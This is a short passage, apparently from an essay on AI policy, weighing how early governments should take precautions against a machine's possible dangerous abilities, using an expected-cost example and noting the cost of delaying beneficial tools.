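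They would still have to decide how early to act. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent a disaster costing $500 billion. It is worth taking if the chance of that disaster is above 0.2%, so a government shouldn't wait until it is confident that the machine has the dangerous ability. But a very low threshold would also trigger precautions against many harmless systems, and delaying a good diagnostic tool can lead to deaths.
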